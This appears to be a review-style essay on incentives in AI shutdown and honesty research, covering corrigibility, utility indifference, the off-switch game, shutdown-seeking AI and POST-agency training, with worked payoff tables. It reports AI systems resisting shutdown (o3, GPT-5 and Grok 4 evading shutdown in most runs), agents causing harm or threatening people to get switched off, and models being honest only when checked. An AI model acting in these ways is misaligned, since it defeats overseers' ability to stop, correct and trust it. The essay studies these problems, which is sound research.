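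Logs can show whether a model edited a test, but not always whether it knew it was breaking a rule, and this matters for training. When Li and colleagues used questions that GPT-4.1 consistently got wrong, training it to admit errors as judged by the answer key mostly eliminated the training's effect on later honesty. Training it to answer according to its own mistaken beliefs restored much of that effect. A judge that penalizes a model for not confessing to an error it couldn't have known about may therefore weaken the honesty it is meant to teach.

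Having several witnesses can help in checking accusations. *Peer prediction*, which *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies to language models, scores a report by how well it helps predict other witnesses' reports, so the scorer doesn't need to know the truth. It works only if the witnesses' information is related, and *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) points out that uninformative reports can sometimes score just as well. Rivals who all agreed to accuse the same innocent agent would predict each other's reports perfectly. A confession about a hidden intention may have no other witnesses to compare it with.

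A developer can avoid this problem by planting the misconduct. Li and colleagues, for example, wrote the secret objectives themselves, so they knew which confessions were true. But the model may learn to be honest only when it expects a check. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), a model from late in the training of OpenAI's o3 line broke promises in 9% of cases when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and far more often when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task.

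## Agents that gain by being switched off

Shutting an agent down ends its work more completely than answering "I don't know" does. If the agent gets more reward from being shut down than from continuing, it has a reason to get someone to switch it off. This would be an extreme case of an agent creating the situation in which stopping is rewarded. So far the case is theoretical, and most work on it consists of proofs and thought experiments.

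### The shutdown problem

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues studied an agent with a shutdown button and two utility functions, which score outcomes numerically. The first scores the agent's normal work and applies until someone presses the button. The second then applies and rewards shutting down. The *shutdown problem* is to combine the two so that the agent shuts down after a press, neither prevents nor causes a press, builds only machines that also obey the button, and otherwise does its normal work.

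Suppose the work is worth 10 to the agent, and it costs the agent 1 either to cause a press or to prevent one.

| Value of shutdown | Causing a press nobody intended | Preventing a press somebody intended |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 11 instead of 10 | 9 instead of 12 |
| 10 | 9 instead of 10 | 9 instead of 10 |
| 8 | 7 instead of 10 | 9 instead of 8 |

If the shutdown value is 12, the agent tries to get itself shut down, and if it is 8, the agent resists. Any value between 9 and 11 is safe in this example, but if manipulating people lowers the agent's payoff by only 0.1, the safe range shrinks to between 9.9 and 10.1. A more capable agent would presumably lose less by manipulating people.

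An agent that gains by being switched off is most dangerous when it can't press the shutdown button itself. Programmers press the button when an agent misbehaves, so the agent may deliberately cause harm to make them press it. A model that says "I don't know" too often has no such incentive to cause harm.

A well-chosen shutdown value can also go out of date. If a project fails halfway and the remaining work is worth only 6, a shutdown value of 10 gives the agent a reason to get itself switched off. If the project goes so well that the remaining work is worth more than 10, the agent has a reason to resist shutdown.

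A designer could add a penalty for manipulating the programmers. Soares and colleagues argue against this because the agent would still gain from any manipulation the penalty doesn't cover, and so would have a reason to look for one.

### Compensating the agent for a press

Another repair is to keep adjusting the value of shutdown so that it always matches the value of the work. *Utility indifference*, a LessWrong page, credits the philosopher Stuart Armstrong with this idea and calls it the first proposal for solving the shutdown problem. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyze, the agent gets an extra payment after a press. For each action a that it could take beforehand, the payment is

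f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a],

where U_N is the utility from normal work, U_S is the utility from shutting down, and E is the average the agent expects. In the example, the payment is −2 when shutdown is worth 12, and +2 when it is worth 8. The agent ends up with 10 in every case, so it won't spend anything to make a press more or less likely.

The compensation also removes any reason to keep the button working. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that writes the software for heavy machinery on a building site. If leaving out the code that stops the machines saves the agent 0.01, its work is worth 10.01 instead of 10. If someone then presses the button, the machines keep running, and the shutdown utility drops from 12 to −988. The compensation rises from −2 to 998.01, which brings the total to 10.01. The agent gains 0.01 whether or not anyone presses the button, so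 it leaves the code out.

The compensating reward can even give the agent a reason to cause a press. Suppose the agent's work is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, it expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button after tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected value without a press is 10, and the agent receives that amount after tails too. Soares and colleagues call this managing the news.

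This resembles the antibiotic policy whose score improved when it handed more patients to the doctor. Dropping the bad cases raises the average of the rest, and here the agent also receives that higher average for the cases it dropped. It would therefore take bad gambles. A bet with a 1% chance of 100 and nothing otherwise is worth 1 on average, but the agent values it at 100 if it has an arm that presses the button after every loss. An agent that couldn't build an arm might commit to doing something destructive after each loss, so that people press the button.

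Soares and colleagues think that calculating the expected value differently might stop the agent from managing the news. They consider its neglect of the button harder to fix, because that follows from the compensation. They also point out that it isn't clear what shutting down should mean for an agent already running a building site, where stopping every machine at once could endanger people nearby.

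*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a way to reward an agent for accepting shutdown without rewarding the shutdown itself. Each action comes in two versions, one that rejects any shutdown signal and one that accepts it. The agent scores both versions as if it would reject the signal, then adds a small bonus δ to the accepting version. It gains nothing by going out of its way to block the signal, since the score already assumes that the signal has no effect. It also gets δ for accepting whether or not a signal arrives, so under this formula it has no reason to provoke one.

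### Deferring because the human knows more

In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the robot's only aim is to benefit a human, and it gets no reward for deferring. It has a plan worth U to the human, but it doesn't know U. It can carry out the plan immediately, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the plan and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

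Without asking, the robot can get E[U] by acting or 0 by switching itself off, so its best choice is worth max(E[U], 0). A rational human allows the plan only if U is positive, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. The value of deferring is the difference:

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

This is never negative, because max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0. It is positive whenever the robot thinks the plan could turn out either good or bad.

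For example, suppose the plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting immediately has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2. Deferring has an expected value of 6, because the human stops the plan whenever it is bad, so the agent gains 4 by deferring.

Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, and asking costs k. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't include a cost of asking, but it is easy to add. If the plan is good with probability p, where p is at least 0.5, the gain from deferring becomes

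10 × (1 − p − e) − k.

| Chance that the plan is good | Perfect human, free to ask | Human wrong 10% of the time, free to ask | Human wrong 10% of the time, asking costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | +4 | +3 | +2 |
| 80% | +2 | +1 | 0 |
| 95% | +0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

When there is no penalty for asking, the robot should defer only if the human is wrong less often than the robot would be if it acted on its own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so offering the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

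Their own model of human error is more realistic than a fixed rate, because the human errs mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, they show that

Δ = s² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows a plan worth U, π′ is its slope, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because the human is more likely to allow better plans. The second is what it would lose if the human overruled it at random. If the human ignores U completely, the slope is zero and deferring never has a positive value.

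A designer might try to make the robot defer more by making it underconfident. Suppose its plans are good 95% of the time, but it believes the figure is 60%. If the human is wrong 10% of the time and asking lowers the payoff by 1, the robot always defers and averages 7.5, whereas acting would average 9. The user gets a worse result even though nobody rewarded the robot for deferring.

However, the robot has no reason to provoke the human into pressing the off switch. It gains from the human's decision only because that decision carries information about the plan, and a press caused by the robot's misbehavior gives it no information about whether the plan was good. If the robot already expects the plan to do harm, it can switch itself off.

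All of this depends on what the robot is uncertain about. Soares and colleagues imagine programmers who tell an agent to maximize people's inner satisfaction and leave it to find out what satisfies them. The agent might study whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. It would treat protests as evidence about how to satisfy people, not that satisfaction was the wrong goal.

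Thorstad (2026) is more optimistic, arguing in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that an urgent request to shut down is strong evidence that continuing could be catastrophic, and that many agents would therefore start to prefer shutdown once someone asked for it. An agent that stops for this reason is serving its user, so its deferral is warranted. The argument assumes that the agent cares at least a little about human preferences, which people worried about shutdown tend to doubt.

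### An AI whose only goal is to shut down

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose building AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down. People would keep the AI from reaching that goal until it had done useful work. For example, they could lock the shutdown button in a safe and offer to open it in exchange for completed tasks.

They claim three advantages:

- Shutdown is easier to define and reward than a goal such as human flourishing. A designer could define it as computing use below some threshold, or train the AI with a large reward for pressing a button.
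- Most goals leave an AI with reasons to keep going. An AI that has made a thousand paperclips might make more in case it had miscounted, and gather ever more resources to be sure. An AI that has shut down can't do anything more.
- The goal works as a tripwire. If the safe has a cryptographic lock and the AI learns to hack, it will use that ability to open the safe and shut down, instead of using it against people.

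The main objection, based on Soares and colleagues' result about a high shutdown value, is that an AI that wants to be switched off may threaten people or do harm until they switch it off. An AI that cares only about shutdown would make a credible threat if that would get it shut down 99% of the time and finishing its tasks would do so 90% of the time.

Goldstein and Robinson reply that the problem lies with the obstacles, and that a shutdown goal lets designers fail safely and try again. If an AI that should draw cute animals produces disturbing pictures to get itself switched off, people switch it off and change its environment before the next attempt. They suggest responding to misbehavior with a slow shutdown, which cuts the AI's computing power until it can do no more harm but leaves it slightly on, so that misbehaving would serve its goal less well than working. They also suggest using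 such AIs only to test the development process and then deploying AIs with other goals, though the deployed AIs would have no shutdown goal to act as a tripwire.

The slow shutdown is the best part of this reply, because it stops the harm without fulfilling the AI's goal. But it works only if people can reduce the AI's power before it does serious damage, and only if the AI expects them to do so. Elsewhere, Goldstein and Robinson note that people could let a dangerous AI shut down immediately. That would end the danger, but a policy of doing so would reward threats. Trying again doesn't help if the first misbehavior is catastrophic. Goldstein and Robinson accept that their approach might fail for superintelligent AI, but argue that critics would have to show that no set of obstacles could work.

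The goal of being shut down can also go wrong in training. An AI rewarded for pressing a shutdown button might learn to value the press instead of the shutdown, then disconnect the button so it could keep pressing. An AI that regarded all its copies as itself might try to destroy them too, along with anything that could run them. The AI might also resist attempts to change its goal, since losing the goal would make shutdown less likely.

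### When death is worth zero

An agent can become shutdown-seeking without anyone giving it that goal. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) analyzed idealized agents in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. These agents are related to AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfectly general learner that no real computer could run. They define death as the point after which an agent receives no more observations and takes no more actions. Because the agent also receives no more reward, it evaluates death as a state with a reward of 0 forever.

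An agent that knows its environment provably avoids certain death if it can receive only positive rewards, and seeks it if it can receive only negative ones. Suppose an agent receives an average reward of 0.6 per step, and the designer subtracts 1 from every reward. Living now gives −0.4 per step while death still gives 0, so the agent prefers to die. If it could not die, the subtraction would not change its behavior, because every option would get worse by the same amount.

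The models that Che and colleagues trained, which learned to stop answering, had a similar incentive. But they could choose whether to answer each question, whereas an agent that gets itself switched off chooses only once, and permanently.

Martin and colleagues suggest using negative rewards as a tripwire, so that an agent would destroy itself once it was competent enough, instead of improving itself further. Goldstein and Robinson cite the idea as a way to build the shutdown goal deeper into training, so that the AI doesn't fixate on a button. Martin and colleagues warn, however, that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk, and that a fairly safe way for it to destroy itself is hard to design.

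An agent never observes its own death, so each time AIXI survives a risk, it becomes more confident that its environment is safe, regardless of the actual danger. If an agent's first attempts to shut itself down failed, it might therefore come to expect further attempts to fail and look for other methods.

### Agents with no preference about when they stop

Thornley (2025) argues in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* that an agent's indifference to shutdown is fragile if the agent can rank every pair of outcomes. If such an agent is exactly indifferent between a short life and a long one, a slight improvement to either breaks the tie and gives it a reason to seek or resist shutdown.

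People don't always have such complete preferences. In Thornley's example, someone chooses at random between pistachio and mint ice cream. They also choose at random between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, though they would always take mint with chips over plain mint. Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between lives of the same length. Such an agent would prefer the life that made its user more money if both lives were equally long. It would have no preference between a short life and a long one, however good either was.

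With some other conditions, this implies that the agent ignores its own influence on when it is shut down. Suppose it scores 5 points if it is shut down early and 10 if it is shut down late, and each is equally likely. It could give up 1 point to raise the chance of a late shutdown to 90%.

| | Score if early | Score if late | Average score | Sum used by Thornley's agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 10 | 7.5 | 15 |
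| Pay to delay shutdown | 4 | 9 | 8.5 | 13 |

An ordinary agent would give something up to delay shutdown, because doing so raises its average score. Thornley's agent wouldn't, because it adds up the scores for each length of time it might run without weighting them by probability. For the same reason, it wouldn't give anything up to bring shutdown forward, even if stopping early were worth more to it. This would hold even if training had given the agent bad goals, such as making as many paperclips as possible. Thornley therefore offers the idea as a third line of defense, in case developers fail to give an agent good goals or a reliable aversion to resisting shutdown.

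To train this, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, repeat the same task many times and reduce the reward for choosing the same length repeatedly. For a coin worth c, the reward is

r = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here i is the number of the current run, a is the number of times the agent has already chosen this length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of this length. λ, which is separate from the error penalty, is 0.9. If an agent chooses the longer of two lengths in each of its first four runs, its fifth run earns 0.81 times the basic reward if long and 1.23 times if short. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so its best policy is to choose a length at random and then collect as much as it can. Dividing by m gives a perfect short run and a perfect long run the same basic reward, so nobody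 has to choose a reward for stopping.

A later online version, *Towards shutdownable agents*, reports results for two language models with 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained the models on written choices between short and long tasks, then tested them on new choices. They also tested whether the models would accept a lower score at each length in return for a better chance of a late shutdown. Training had not covered this trade-off.

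| Before → after training | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of choosing the longer task | 99.5% → 48.7% | 78.9% → 50.2% |
| Probability of paying to delay shutdown | 62% → 30% | 42% → 23% |
| Prompts where paying was the most likely choice | 59% → 1% | 53% → 0% |

The random choice transferred almost perfectly to new tasks. The models paid to delay shutdown about half as often as before, though a fully neutral agent would never pay. Llama also became less likely to delay shutdown when doing so raised its score at every length. In all the main tests, the models could only delay shutdown, so the results don't show whether this training would stop a model from causing an early shutdown if it gained from one.

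Thorstad objects that the method makes agents less useful. In one of the simple grid worlds used for training, an agent can collect a coin worth 2 before it shuts down, or press a button that delays shutdown and collect a coin worth 4. An ordinary agent always gets 4, but a neutral agent presses the button half the time and averages 3. If the second coin were worth 100, the neutral agent would average 51. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness omits this loss, because it compares an agent only with the best run of the same length. Thornley answers that real actions nearly always leave some chance of each run length, so the agent has definite preferences and needn't choose at random. The researchers plan to test how useful such agents are, but haven't yet.

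Researchers have also tested released models for resistance to shutdown. *ShutdownMod* (2026) tests whether current agents comply with shutdown requests. Thorstad reviews a study by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the prompt told them to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

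The instructions asked the models to solve problems and gave them no reason to value stopping, so they were more likely to fail by resisting shutdown. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that three leading models stopped resisting when the prompt also explained that they could allow the shutdown by continuing to request the next problem.
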